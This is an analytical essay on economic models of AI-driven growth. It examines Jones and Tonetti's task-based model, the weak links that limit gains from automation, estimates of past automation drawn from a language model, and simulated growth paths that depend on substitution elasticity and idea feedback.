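However, computers' share fell surprisingly little. If σ were 0.3 and computers went on doing the same tasks, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing would cut their share from 4.3% to about 0.9%. The actual price fell much further over the period, yet the share only came down to 3.0%. Either σ is closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti assume, or computers took over many new tasks. They favour the second explanation, and the disappearance of travel agents and typists makes it plausible. But the share alone can't distinguish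 between the two, so it supports a σ below 1 without showing how far below.

Computers are also an imperfect guide to AI because they accounted for such a small share of costs to begin with. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in tasks worth 4.3% of costs adds only 1.9% to output if nothing else changes. Infinite productivity in a third or a half of all tasks would have a much larger effect, even under the same theory. The record of computing is therefore good evidence that a huge improvement in one input need not transform growth, but it is much weaker evidence about a technology that can do most kinds of mental work.

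Limited demand may also explain why extra output of one kind adds little. In Noahpinion's *Roundup 83 I told you so*, Noah Smith notes that developers are using AI to release many more new apps, while the number of apps with significant usage is falling. Production bottlenecks should have prevented the increase in releases, so he suspects that people don't want much more of what generative AI makes. This explanation may be compatible with the bottleneck theory, because users have limited time, and a limited appetite for any one good is another form of low substitutability. More apps, for example, don't make up for a shortage of housing. However, faster distribution or better management would not relieve a shortage of demand.

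### Why damage could come before the benefits

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. Jones gives the example of a bad actor using an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an attack could happen before machines can do everything else.

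The infinite-productivity formula needs only a small change to show this. If the productivity of tasks with cost share s changes by a factor m, and nobody moves, then:

new output / old output = [(1−s) + s · m^(−r)]^(−1/r)

Suppose some tasks account for 1% of output and σ = 0.2, so that r is 4. A tenfold gain in those tasks shrinks the second term from 0.01 to almost nothing, and output rises by about 0.25%. A tenfold loss multiplies the same term by 10⁴, from 0.01 to 100. The bracket is then 100.99 and its fourth root is about 3.17, so output falls to 1/3.17 of its old level, a drop of about 68%.

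| σ | Tenfold gain in 1% of the economy | Tenfold loss in 1% of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.25% | −68% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% |
| 1 | +2.3% | −2.3% |

Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, credits the 68% to Jones and Tonetti and connects it with two failures in US aviation in November 2026, neither of which involved an attacker. A newly installed router at a radio facility in Arkansas flooded the aviation network with data and led to a nationwide ground stop. Days later, Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed, which delayed more than 1,000 flights. In both cases, a tiny part of the industry held up a large part of it.

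The 68% loss applies only at first, before anyone has responded. At Delta, crews fell back on manual workarounds, and most of the flights were delayed rather than cancelled. In the theory, if workers and equipment could move freely to the damaged tasks, about 6% of all inputs would end up there instead of 1%, and the lasting loss of output would be only about 6%. Spare capacity helps even more. If a backup keeps half of the damaged service running, so that productivity falls by half instead of tenfold, the immediate loss at σ = 0.2 is 3.4%.

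Neely accepts that redundant systems sometimes solve the problem, but adds that manual skills decay as automation succeeds. A hospital that hasn't used paper records for twenty years can't simply go back to them. This is a good reason to think that σ is lower in an emergency than over a decade, and that the emergency value may fall as automation spreads. Gains and damage are therefore asymmetric, but the size of the asymmetry depends on how long a failure lasts and whether people have kept a substitute ready.

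Jones would use the years before the large gains arrive to prepare for them. He thinks spending a third of 1% of US GDP, about $100 billion, on AI safety is easy to justify because AI companies don't bear all the risk they create. The growth model supports only part of this argument. It implies that a successful attack on an essential service would be expensive, but the likelihood of an attack depends on how AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders, and the model includes neither the likelihood nor the balance.

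### How large a rise, and how soon

The published article describes two possible futures for the next 25 to 30 years, one in which AI greatly accelerates growth and one in which it is business as usual. Jones expects the outcome to lie somewhere between them. He doesn't predict that growth will stay at 2%, and he thinks it could exceed 5% a year if machines eventually remove almost all the weak links. According to the author's note in the article's Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic contacted him about joining the company when the article was already in proof. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 and is a paid employee of Anthropic.

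He also gives a reason for delay that doesn't depend on σ, which is that new technologies often need other changes before they deliver their full benefits. Factories built around a single steam engine had to rearrange production, and sometimes move, before they could benefit from small electric motors placed wherever the work was. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In his Stanford talk, Jones gave the more recent example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. AI software could spread faster than electric motors did because it runs on devices people already own, but firms would still have to reorganise their work around it.

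Moll and Imas share this view of timing. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase borrowed from Milton Friedman's account of monetary policy. For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this is not a forecast, and they don't discuss 2080 or 2100.

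They advise thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is implicitly predicting growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth also can't jump overnight, so if it started at 2% and rose steadily, it would have to pass 7% by the end of the 15 years for income to double. The exercise is useful because most people can picture being twice as rich more easily than they can picture growth of 16.6%. It can't rule out high growth, though, since a hundredfold rise in income sounds absurd partly because nobody has experienced one.

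Moll and Imas then list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, personal services and scarce physical inputs.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
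- AI automates research and makes technology itself grow explosively.

The second assumption reflects weak links and Baumol's cost disease. The fourth concerns the same danger that worries Jones, here as a direct drag on growth.

The five conditions are not independent, and meeting one can make another more likely. Fast automation of the whole economy, for example, would leave fewer scarce human services to spend money on. If each condition had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would therefore be higher than the 17% it would be if they were independent. The fifth may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation gives growth of 30% a year from more machines and AI workers alone, with no new technology. The case against double-digit growth by 2040 therefore depends mostly on how fast and how widely automation spreads, and on how willing people are to pay for things that machines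 can't make.

Moll and Imas have also bet that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year up to 2033. Winning would be weak evidence for their baseline, because they would also win if growth were 12% a year, which would refute the claim that 10% is extremely unlikely. Their baseline of 4 to 5% growth is more than double the historical rate, and close to what the cognitive-work example gives if its 78% gain arrives over twenty years.

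Daron Acemoglu made a much more sceptical estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a working paper of May 2024. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, AI would raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade, leaving productivity at most 1% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. A month later, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points a year, or about 7% after a decade. That would nearly double the 0.8% TFP growth that US private nonfarm business recorded in 2025.

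Both estimates date from a time when AI could do far less. Jones cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software projects AI can complete on its own. In June 2024, the best systems succeeded half the time at projects that take a person about 11 minutes. By the middle of 2026, that had risen to 12 hours. An estimate based on the tasks AI could take over in 2024 is therefore probably too low for the whole decade, though the tests cover only software, a small part of the economy.

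## How much past growth came from automation

Machines have been taking over tasks for generations, so the past offers some evidence on what more automation would do. Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation contributed to US growth, using official productivity data for private business (1950 to 2023), agriculture (1950 to 2021) and four industries: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software (1987 to 2017). In the 29 March 2026 version of their paper, they find that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. They also find that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of total factor productivity (TFP) growth would have disappeared.

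Both results depend heavily on a language model's estimate of how many tasks machines did in each decade. The March version warns that its numbers may change. A later version, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November.

### Why the switch itself adds nothing

In the earlier invoice example, the firm kept its clerk because an invoice cost $3 by hand and $4 by machine. Suppose the machine gradually improves until it also costs $3 per invoice. Switching then saves the firm nothing at first, but savings grow if the machine keeps improving faster than the clerk. If the machine's productivity grows by 4% a year and the clerk's by 0.5%, with wages and rental prices unchanged, an invoice costs $2.03 by machine after ten years, compared with $2.85 by hand. After twenty years, the costs are $1.37 and $2.72.

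Jones and Tonetti prove the same result for the whole economy. As long as costs change smoothly, firms automate each task when a machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP growth. Automation still raises TFP growth because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast.

The share of growth due to automation therefore depends on how long after the switch to machines we keep counting the gains. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. If a firm counts as new only in its first year, Apple and Google contributed very little as new firms. If every firm founded since 1900 counts as new, new firms account for nearly all growth. The same ambiguity affects case studies that compare a firm that automated with one that didn't, because the measured difference also includes every improvement in the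 machines since the switch.

The zero also depends on costs changing gradually. If a machine suddenly appeared that could process an invoice for 30 cents, the firm would save $2.70 per invoice from the first day. Gradual change reasonably describes most machinery over seventy years, but it may fit AI less well if a single new model can take over many tasks at a fraction of their former cost.

### Splitting TFP growth in two

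TFP growth is the average improvement across tasks, weighted by cost, plus anything that raises productivity everywhere, such as better product quality or a better allocation of resources between firms. Machines' tasks carry a weight equal to the capital share, and people's tasks carry the rest. Rearranging gives the paper's key equation:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

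The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus productivity growth from other sources. The second term, automation's contribution, is the extra improvement that machines bring multiplied by the share of costs to which it applies. For private business, the March figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

Official accounts provide TFP growth and the capital share, but not the baseline or the gap between machines and people. Jones and Tonetti work these out in three steps:

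1. They calculate how fast a unit of labour became more effective, using output per unit of labour and the labour share. For private business this was 2.3% a year.
2. They subtract the part due to concentration. When machines take over tasks, the same workforce has fewer tasks left to do and can put more labour into each. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, and these tasks employ an average amount of labour, concentration adds x/(1−σ). With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, that is 2.4 points, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%.
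3. They subtract the baseline from TFP growth and divide by the capital share, which gives a gap of 3.6 points before rounding of the inputs.

A baseline of about zero is plausible even though people are much better educated than in 1950, because the official accounts have already taken out the contribution of education. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

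The same method suggests, more strangely, that each unit of capital in private business became less effective, by 1.0% a year. Capital also became less effective in retail (by 1.7% a year) and software (1.2%), though not in agriculture or computers. Jones and Tonetti credit Alwyn Young with the first detailed evidence of this decline, in an unpublished 2025 paper. Young used a different measure of output, which includes the materials and services that firms buy from one another, and suggested that a model based on tasks might explain the finding.

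In the task model, automation naturally produces this decline because a given stock of machines has to cover more tasks. Less capital is then available for each task, which can outweigh the improvement in the machines themselves. Young's finding is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a language model, and it hardly depends on σ while income shares are stable. It suggests that automation mattered, but it can't show how much, since a decline in productivity from other sources could also have contributed.

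### Which tasks machines take over first

Step 2 depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks that pass to machines employ, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. If they employ more, automation frees more labour, concentration explains more of the 2.3%, and the true baseline is lower. So −0.1% is a maximum for the baseline and 3.6 points is a minimum for the gap.

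The justification is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution refined human walking, dexterity and vision over millions of years, but it did not prepare people for chess or complex mathematics. Essential tasks that are hard for people take many hours of labour. If machines are relatively good at those tasks, the tasks with high labour costs will tend to be automated first.

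This is plausible as a tendency, but elderly care and construction are obvious exceptions. Jones and Tonetti say future work could test the assumption. It matters because step 2 multiplies the automation rate by the relative amount of labour in the automated tasks. If those tasks employed only half the average amount, the results would change as much as if the automation rate were halved.

### Asking a language model about the past

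Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring a team of research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but chose Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that uses a language model to gather sources and write reports.

They first ask the model for a list of 100 to 150 tasks that are essential to an industry. People must be able to do each task in principle, and the industry must have needed it in 1950 as well as today. For motor vehicles, the instructions give engine assembly, tyre attachment and windshield installation as examples. In a second request, the model estimates how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017, with percentages for partial automation. It must use empirical sources on the industry and may not use macroeconomic theory, which reduces the risk that it just repeats what growth economists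 assume.

Averaging over all tasks gives the share that machines do. In private business, this share rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. People's share fell from 67% to 19%, or about 1.7% a year. Step 2 uses this as the automation rate. In recent years, machines' share was about 50% in retail and more than 85% in computers.

A figure such as 81% depends on how one divides the work into tasks. Each task counts equally, which is correct in the economic model, but a list that splits a mechanised paint shop into ten tasks and management into two will show more automation than a list that does the opposite. The instructions tell the language model not to neglect tasks that are fully mechanised today, which guards against forgetting them but could lead it to list too many. The instructions also show signs of haste, since the published version for motor vehicles asks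 the language model to consider the fraction of farms that have automated a task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version.

In the version of 15 January 2026, Jones and Tonetti call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. In the March version, they promise to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would at least show how much the answers vary. But repetition can't reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time, so having historians check even one industry by hand would tell us more.

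### What freezing automation would have cost

To calculate automation's share of growth, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines took over no new tasks after a certain year, while machines, people and everything else kept improving at their actual rates.

In private business, machines would have spent 73 years getting better at the same third of all tasks. With σ below 1, these tasks would have become so cheap that their share of costs fell to almost zero, whereas capital's actual share rose to 42%. The 3.6-point gap would then have applied to almost none of the economy. TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 points lower than the actual 1.2% a year. If TFP growth had been 87% lower, TFP would have risen by about 12% over the 73 years instead of about 140%.

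The table gives the March results for each sector. The freeze begins in 1950 for private business and agriculture, and in 1987 for the others.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Automation rate | Baseline, at most | Gap between machines and people, at least | TFP growth lost in the freeze, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
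| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

Computers have the fastest automation and the widest gap, but the smallest guaranteed loss from a freeze. Their baseline can be as high as 9% a year, so most of the industry's rapid growth may have come from other sources, such as better chip designs. Agriculture also has a high baseline, but its gap is the smallest of the six, and farm machinery would still have accounted for about 13% of costs in a freeze.

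A gap adds less to TFP growth when capital's share of costs is small. In retail, that share averaged only 20%, so an 8.5-point gap added less than 2 points a year.

The 87% for private business is higher than the figure for any single industry, mainly because that freeze starts in 1950, and a longer freeze gives the machines' share of costs more time to shrink. This also helps explain why short summaries of the research differ. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, puts automation's part in past growth at "around half", close to the results for motor vehicles, retail and software. The January paper said that a freeze in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth in private business.

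Jones and Tonetti use the freeze on automation only as an accounting device. They acknowledge that research effort would have shifted if a government had actually banned further automation in 1950, so these percentages don't predict the effect of such a ban. Inventors would probably have given up on some machines and looked for ways to make people more productive, which would have reduced the loss. But a poorer economy would have paid for less research.

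### How far the results depend on the inputs

The March version repeats the calculations with other values of σ, and with an automation rate half as high as the language model's. These are the results for private business:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Gap, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
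| TFP growth lost in the freeze, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

A loss of 134% means TFP would have fallen by about 0.4% a year, because the baseline is negative at σ = 0.5. It is hard to believe that people and everything else apart from machines got worse by almost 1% a year for seven decades. This is evidence against either such a high σ or the language model's automation rate.

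A higher σ makes past automation look more important because it raises the concentration effect in step 2, from 1.9 points at σ = 0.1 to 3.4 at σ = 0.5. The choice of σ also explains why the results changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, used σ = 0.5 in the slides for a talk on 9 January 2026 and reported a gap of 6.2 points and a loss of 134%, matching the third column. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3, and the gap fell to 3.6 points even though the underlying history of automation had not changed. Even at σ = 0.1, automation accounts for more than half of TFP growth.

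The automation rate matters much more. Halving it reduces the gap in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1. The March version leaves the corresponding loss from a freeze blank, but the loss would be less than 0.04 points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth, because the 0.1-point gap applies to an average of 35% of costs. In the January slides, halving the rate at σ = 0.5 reduced the loss from 134% to 45%.

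Halving the automation rate corresponds to only a moderate error in the share of tasks that machines do. The rate would be half as high if that share had risen from 33% in 1950 to 64% in 2023, rather than to 81%. A language model working from a list of tasks could easily be wrong by that much.

Judging by the paper's own numbers, the rate may also be somewhat too high. For the simulations in the second half, Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year. With a baseline of −0.1%, productivity from all other sources must then have shrunk by 0.6% a year since 1950. Worsening misallocation could explain this, but so could a smaller error in the automation rate. If productivity from the other sources had not changed, the rate could have been at most about 1.3%. Machines would then have done 73% of tasks in 2023, and the gap would still be 2 points.

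The claim that machines improved at least 3 points faster than people in every sector is therefore fragile. With the rate halved, the minimum gap is 2.2 points in retail, 2.0 in computers, 1.4 in motor vehicles, 0.7 in agriculture and −1.0 in software. These are still minimums, so the true gaps could be much larger. The negative figure for software means only that the accounts can no longer rule out that people improved faster than machines there.

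The mechanism is more certain than the numbers. A tractor improves faster than a person with a hoe, and farms gained from tractors by using them for more of the work. But the 87% is only as reliable as the language model's history of automation. The same uncertainty affects the paper's simulations of future growth, which treat the 3.6 points as exact. The simulated acceleration is probably too fast if the estimated automation rate is too high, and may be too slow if the true gap is well above its minimum.

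Coey criticises the paper's forecasts but calls its account of the past "very reasonable". He doubts whether relationships estimated from more than forty years of data still hold after the AI progress of the last three to five years, and better historical data would not settle the question.

### Other readings of the same history

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu reached rather different results in 2024 without using a language model. According to Jones and Tonetti, Jones and Liu inferred both the share of automated tasks and the average productivity of machines from industry data. This required them to assume that productivity grew only through automation and better machines, and not through any improvement in people. They found that the average productivity of machines in manufacturing had grown little since 1960.

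The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that machines improve fast. Jones and Tonetti measure how fast machines improve at tasks they already do. An average over all automated tasks can stay flat while every machine improves, because machines keep entering new tasks at which they are still poor. Similarly, a school's average reading score can stay the same for decades although every pupil improves, because beginners replace the leavers each year. This may not explain the whole difference, and the studies also make different assumptions about people and other sources of growth.

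Both studies explain the stable capital share by the two opposing forces that Aghion and colleagues described, the spread of automation and the falling cost of automated tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) offer another explanation in *Automation and New Tasks*. In their framework, automation always reduces labour's share of income, but the economy also creates new tasks at which people have the advantage, which raises that share. They too infer the changes from industry data. They attribute the slower growth of US employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, and to fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

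Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model. When every task is essential, adding one can reduce output because it creates another potential weak link. They treat new work as a new way to do an old task. For example, ploughing with an ox and driving a satellite-guided tractor are both ways to till the soil. This keeps the model simple, and they argue that a version with new kinds of goods would give many of the same predictions.

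Leaving out new tasks could, however, seriously distort the measurement. The language model's list contains only tasks that existed in 1950, so it excludes work such as repairing computers. If people have kept gaining new tasks, their share of all tasks has fallen more slowly than their share of the tasks on the list. The true automation rate would then be lower than 1.7%, and new tasks, as well as cheaper machines, would have helped hold down the capital share.

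## Simulated futures with both forces in one model

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti build a model that includes both the feedback between automation and ideas and the weak links that slow it. They take most of the model's numbers from the measurements of past automation and run it from 2020. With one set of numbers, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. With another, it starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Unless another date is given, the figures here come from the paper's 29 March 2026 version.

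### How the model works

The model numbers tasks from 0, the easiest for machines, to 1, the hardest, and calls a typical task i. It has eight equations:

| Part | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Y = Z · [∫ Y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1)) | The constant-elasticity formula combines all tasks, with σ at 0.3. Z is productivity from all other sources. |
| Each task | Y(i) = M(i) · K(i) + H · L(i) | Machines or people can do the task, and firms choose the cheaper. |
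| Machines' productivity | M(i) = Q^θₘ · f(i) | Ideas improve machines at every task, but f(i) is lower at harder tasks. |
| People's productivity | H = Q^θₚ | Ideas improve people equally at every task. |
| New ideas | dQ/dt = q · R^λ · Q^φ | The idea production function from before, with λ at 1 and φ at −2. |
| Use of output | Y = C + I + R | 20% of output goes to investment, a fixed share to research, and the rest to consumption. |
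| Stock of machines | dK/dt = I − 0.05 · K | Investment adds machines, and 5% of them wear out each year. |
| Population | L grows by 1% a year | |

The exponents θₘ and θₚ determine how much more productive new ideas make machines and people. In the slower of the two settings, θₘ is 4.13 and θₚ is 0.5, so 1% more ideas makes machines about 4.1% more productive and people 0.5%. Ideas start out growing by 1% a year, so these are also the initial yearly rates of improvement, and their difference is the 3.6-point gap from the historical accounts. The 0.5% for people is an assumption that Jones and Tonetti write they chose "via introspection", to fit the low baseline they found in the data.

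The pace of automation is a result of the model rather than an input, since firms automate each task once a machine costs no more than a worker. On a steady path, the appendix gives:

automation rate = (machines' improvement − people's improvement + growth of income per person) / µ

The number µ (mu) measures how steeply machines' productivity falls as tasks get harder. If it falls steeply, a given improvement in machines lets them take over few new tasks.

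Automating the production of goods also automates research here, because the model measures research effort R in output rather than in researchers. A laboratory in effect buys the same bundle of tasks as a hospital or a car buyer. When machines take over bookkeeping or welding, each dollar of research spending buys more. Economists call this a "lab equipment" model. Jones and Tonetti therefore don't need a second list of tasks for research, but research is always exactly as automated as everything else. By their count, machines already did 81% of tasks in 2023. That seems high for a laboratory, but the model also rules out AI transforming laboratories long before it transforms building sites.

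The fixed shares for investment and research probably slow the acceleration. Jones's accounting shows that a good part of past growth came from a rising share of resources going to research, but the model keeps that share fixed. It also keeps investment at 20% of output, even when growth reaches 10% a year and an extra machine would presumably earn a great deal.

### Two speeds and three endings

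Jones and Tonetti describe the slow path as AI continuing historical patterns. It uses the gap between machines and people that they found in private business. For the fast path, they raise θₘ to 9.96, which widens the gap to the 9.5 points a year they found in the computer industry. The parameters for people, research, saving and population are the same in both paths.

Jones labels the fast path "Moore's Law everywhere" in slides dated 1 May 2026, which makes it sound more extreme than it is. The 9.5-point gap excludes the computer industry's high baseline. The industry's TFP grew by 12.8% a year, whereas income on the fast path initially grows by 4.2% a year.

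Both paths can end in three ways, depending on how good machines eventually become at the hardest task.

| Case | Who does the last tasks | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Machines do every task by some finite date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| Incomplete automation | People keep 3% of tasks forever | Falls to zero | 0.5% a year |
| Baseline | People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never gets there | Settles at about 36% | 19% a year on the slow path; explodes on the fast path |

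If automation stays incomplete, machines end up doing 97% of the tasks, but their share of income falls to almost nothing. Their work becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the few tasks people still do, and the economy can then grow only as fast as people become more productive at those tasks. This is the end point of Baumol's cost disease, though income is still much higher than today. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if people kept 5% of tasks, perfectly automating the other 95% would multiply output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If the freed workers all moved to the remaining human tasks, output would instead rise about 72-fold.

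On the slow path, the three cases look the same for about 75 years. People did 19% of tasks in 2023, and if that share shrinks by 1.7% a year, it is still about 5% after 75 years. A floor of 3% makes no difference until the human share gets close to it, so nobody could tell from this century's growth figures which of the three cases would occur. On the fast path, the human share reaches 3% before 2060, and the cases diverge within a working lifetime.

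### Results by version

The table gives the baseline case. Income is compared with a trend line on which growth never accelerates.

| Version and path | Growth of income per person | Income compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, single path | 1.4% at the start, 1.8% in 2040, 2.4% in 2060, 4.3% in 2100 | 4% higher in 2040, 19% higher in 2060, 2.45 times as high in 2100 |
| March 2026, slow path | 2.0% at the start, 2.2% in 2050, 2.5% in 2075, 2.9% in 2100 | 3%, 13% and 35% higher |
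| May 2026, slow path | 2.0% at the start, then 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0% | 4%, 15% and 38% higher |
| March 2026, fast path | 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 | 1.4 times as high in 2030, 2.4 times in 2040, 7.4 times in 2050 |
| May 2026, fast path | 4.7% at the start, 7.3% in 2030, 13.0% in 2040 | 1.5, 3.2 and 23.5 times as high |

On the slow path, the growth and income figures are consistent with each other in 2050, 2075 and 2100, but not in 2060. In the text of the March version, Jones and Tonetti put the 13% income gain in 2060. That can't be right if growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, as they write in the introduction. Income would then be only about 6% above trend in 2060, so the slow path is slower than the 13% figure suggests.

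The January version looks faster than the slow path of March, but Jones and Tonetti measured its gains against a lower trend, with growth starting at 1.4% instead of 2%. By 2060, after forty years, income had reached 2.1 times its starting level, including the 19% gain from acceleration. That is slightly less than the 2.2 times it would have reached if growth had continued at its historical rate of 2%.

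Small differences at the start have large effects on the fast path. Between the March and May versions, its initial growth rate rose by half a percentage point and income in 2050 went from 7.4 to 23.5 times trend, so the exact figures for 2050 deserve little weight. In both versions, growth passes 6% by 2030 and roughly 10% by about 2040, and income becomes infinite within another twenty years or so unless people keep doing some essential tasks.

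Jones and Tonetti published a further version on 23 November 2026, so the May figures are not final either. The most likely change is a lower σ, because the value of 0.2 that Bayesian Investor reported in July is also consistent with the 68% loss that Neely quoted in November.

### Why the slow path speeds up at all

Jones and Tonetti attribute the acceleration to the flywheel. On the slow path, however, most of the acceleration seems to depend on a detail of the calibration. Productivity from other sources (Z in the table of equations) shrank by 0.6% a year in the historical accounts, but in the simulation this decline slowly fades to zero.

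The fading matters because the loop starts out almost exactly in balance. Total output grows by 3% a year at first, 2% from income per person and 1% from population, and research spending grows with it. With φ at −2, research has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year. The loop therefore keeps ideas growing at a constant rate until something else speeds it up.

Growth starts to accelerate because the decline in Z fades, and the flywheel then amplifies the acceleration. Once investment has adjusted, a decline of 0.6% a year lowers growth by about 0.9 points, because lower output also means fewer machines. If the decline never faded, growth would drift slightly below 2%. If it fades by 1% of its size each year, a rough solution of the model's equations gives growth of 2.2% in 2050, 2.5% in 2075 and 2.9% in 2100, the same as the March figures. By 2100, the flywheel accounts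 for nearly half of the extra growth.

But the decline in Z may only reflect an overestimate of past automation. In that case Z has no decline to recover from, and the true feedback is weaker as well. The fast path depends much less on whether Z declined. On that path, output and research grow by more than 5% a year from the start, well above the 3% that ideas need, so the feedback accelerates even without a recovery in Z.

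### How strong the loop is

The feedback strength Φ has a more detailed formula here than in the one-equation version of the loop:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) · (θₚ + s/(1−s) · θₘ)

Here s is the capital share, which settles at 36% in the baseline case. On the slow path, a 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5% more productive and machines 4.13% more productive. The machines' gain is multiplied by s/(1−s), or 0.57, because it applies only to the tasks machines do, but the extra output also pays for more machines. Income therefore rises by 0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13, or about 2.86%. An extra 1% of income pays for 1% more research, which eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of 1%. Multiplying 2.86 by one third gives a Φ of 0.95. The same calculation with a θₘ of 9.96 gives a Φ of 2.06 for the fast path.

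When Φ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and growth of income per person settles at Φ · n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. For the slow path, this is 0.95 × 1%/0.05, or 19% a year. Population growth adds 1% a year to output, which leads to ideas that add another 0.95%, which lead to ideas that add 0.90%, and so on. The rounds add up to 20%, and subtracting the 1% population growth leaves 19% per person.

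The economy needs centuries to work through those rounds. As long as Φ is below 1, the growth rate of ideas can rise by at most 1% of itself each year, for instance from 1% to 1.01%, because ultimately only population growth pushes it up. At that pace, it takes at least 70 years to double. Even without the decline in Z, growth would take about 170 years to get halfway to 19%, and the decline makes this considerably longer. The 19% also assumes that population grows by 1% a year throughout. At half that rate, the long-run figure would be 9.5%, and with a constant population it would be zero. The 19% is therefore better read as a sign that Φ is close to 1 than as a forecast.

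On the fast path, Φ is well above 1 and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti check the timing with the one-equation formula, which gives infinite income after 1/(1.06 × 0.042) ≈ 23 years. The full simulation takes almost 40 years. They attribute the delay to weak links, but part of it arises simply because ideas in the full model initially grow by only 1% a year, while everything in the single equation already grows by 4.2%.

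On the slow path, Φ is 0.95, so close to the explosive threshold of 1 that an apparent misprint would push it over. The baseline capital share equals 1/(µ(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti list µ as 3.46, which gives a share of 41% and a Φ of 1.14. Their reported share of 36% and Φ of 0.95 require a µ of 3.93, the value they list for a neighbouring parameter, so the two values were probably swapped. The results still stand. With everything else unchanged, Φ passes 1 if the capital share settles just under 38%, and the actual share was 42% in 2023.

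### How Φ depends on σ and the automation rate

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that connects Φ to measurable quantities:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1−σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is people's own improvement and the 3% is the growth of total output. The middle term is the concentration effect from the historical accounts, which grows with σ.

Jones and Tonetti calculate two of the values in this table, for automation rates of 1.7% and 4% at σ = 0.3. The other entries come from their formula but don't appear in the paper.

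| σ | Φ at a rate of 0.85% (half the estimate) | Φ at 1.7% (private business) | Φ at 4% (computers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 2.83 |

At the computer industry's automation rate, growth explodes for every σ in the table. At the rate for private business, it explodes only if σ is above about 0.32, just over the 0.3 used in the March version. This explains the biggest difference between versions. In January, with σ at 0.5, Jones and Tonetti reported a Φ of 1.40 and an economy that eventually exploded on historical trends alone. In March, with σ at 0.3, the same trends produced steady growth in the very long run. At σ = 0.2, long-run growth would be about 7% a year instead of 19%, if nothing else changed.

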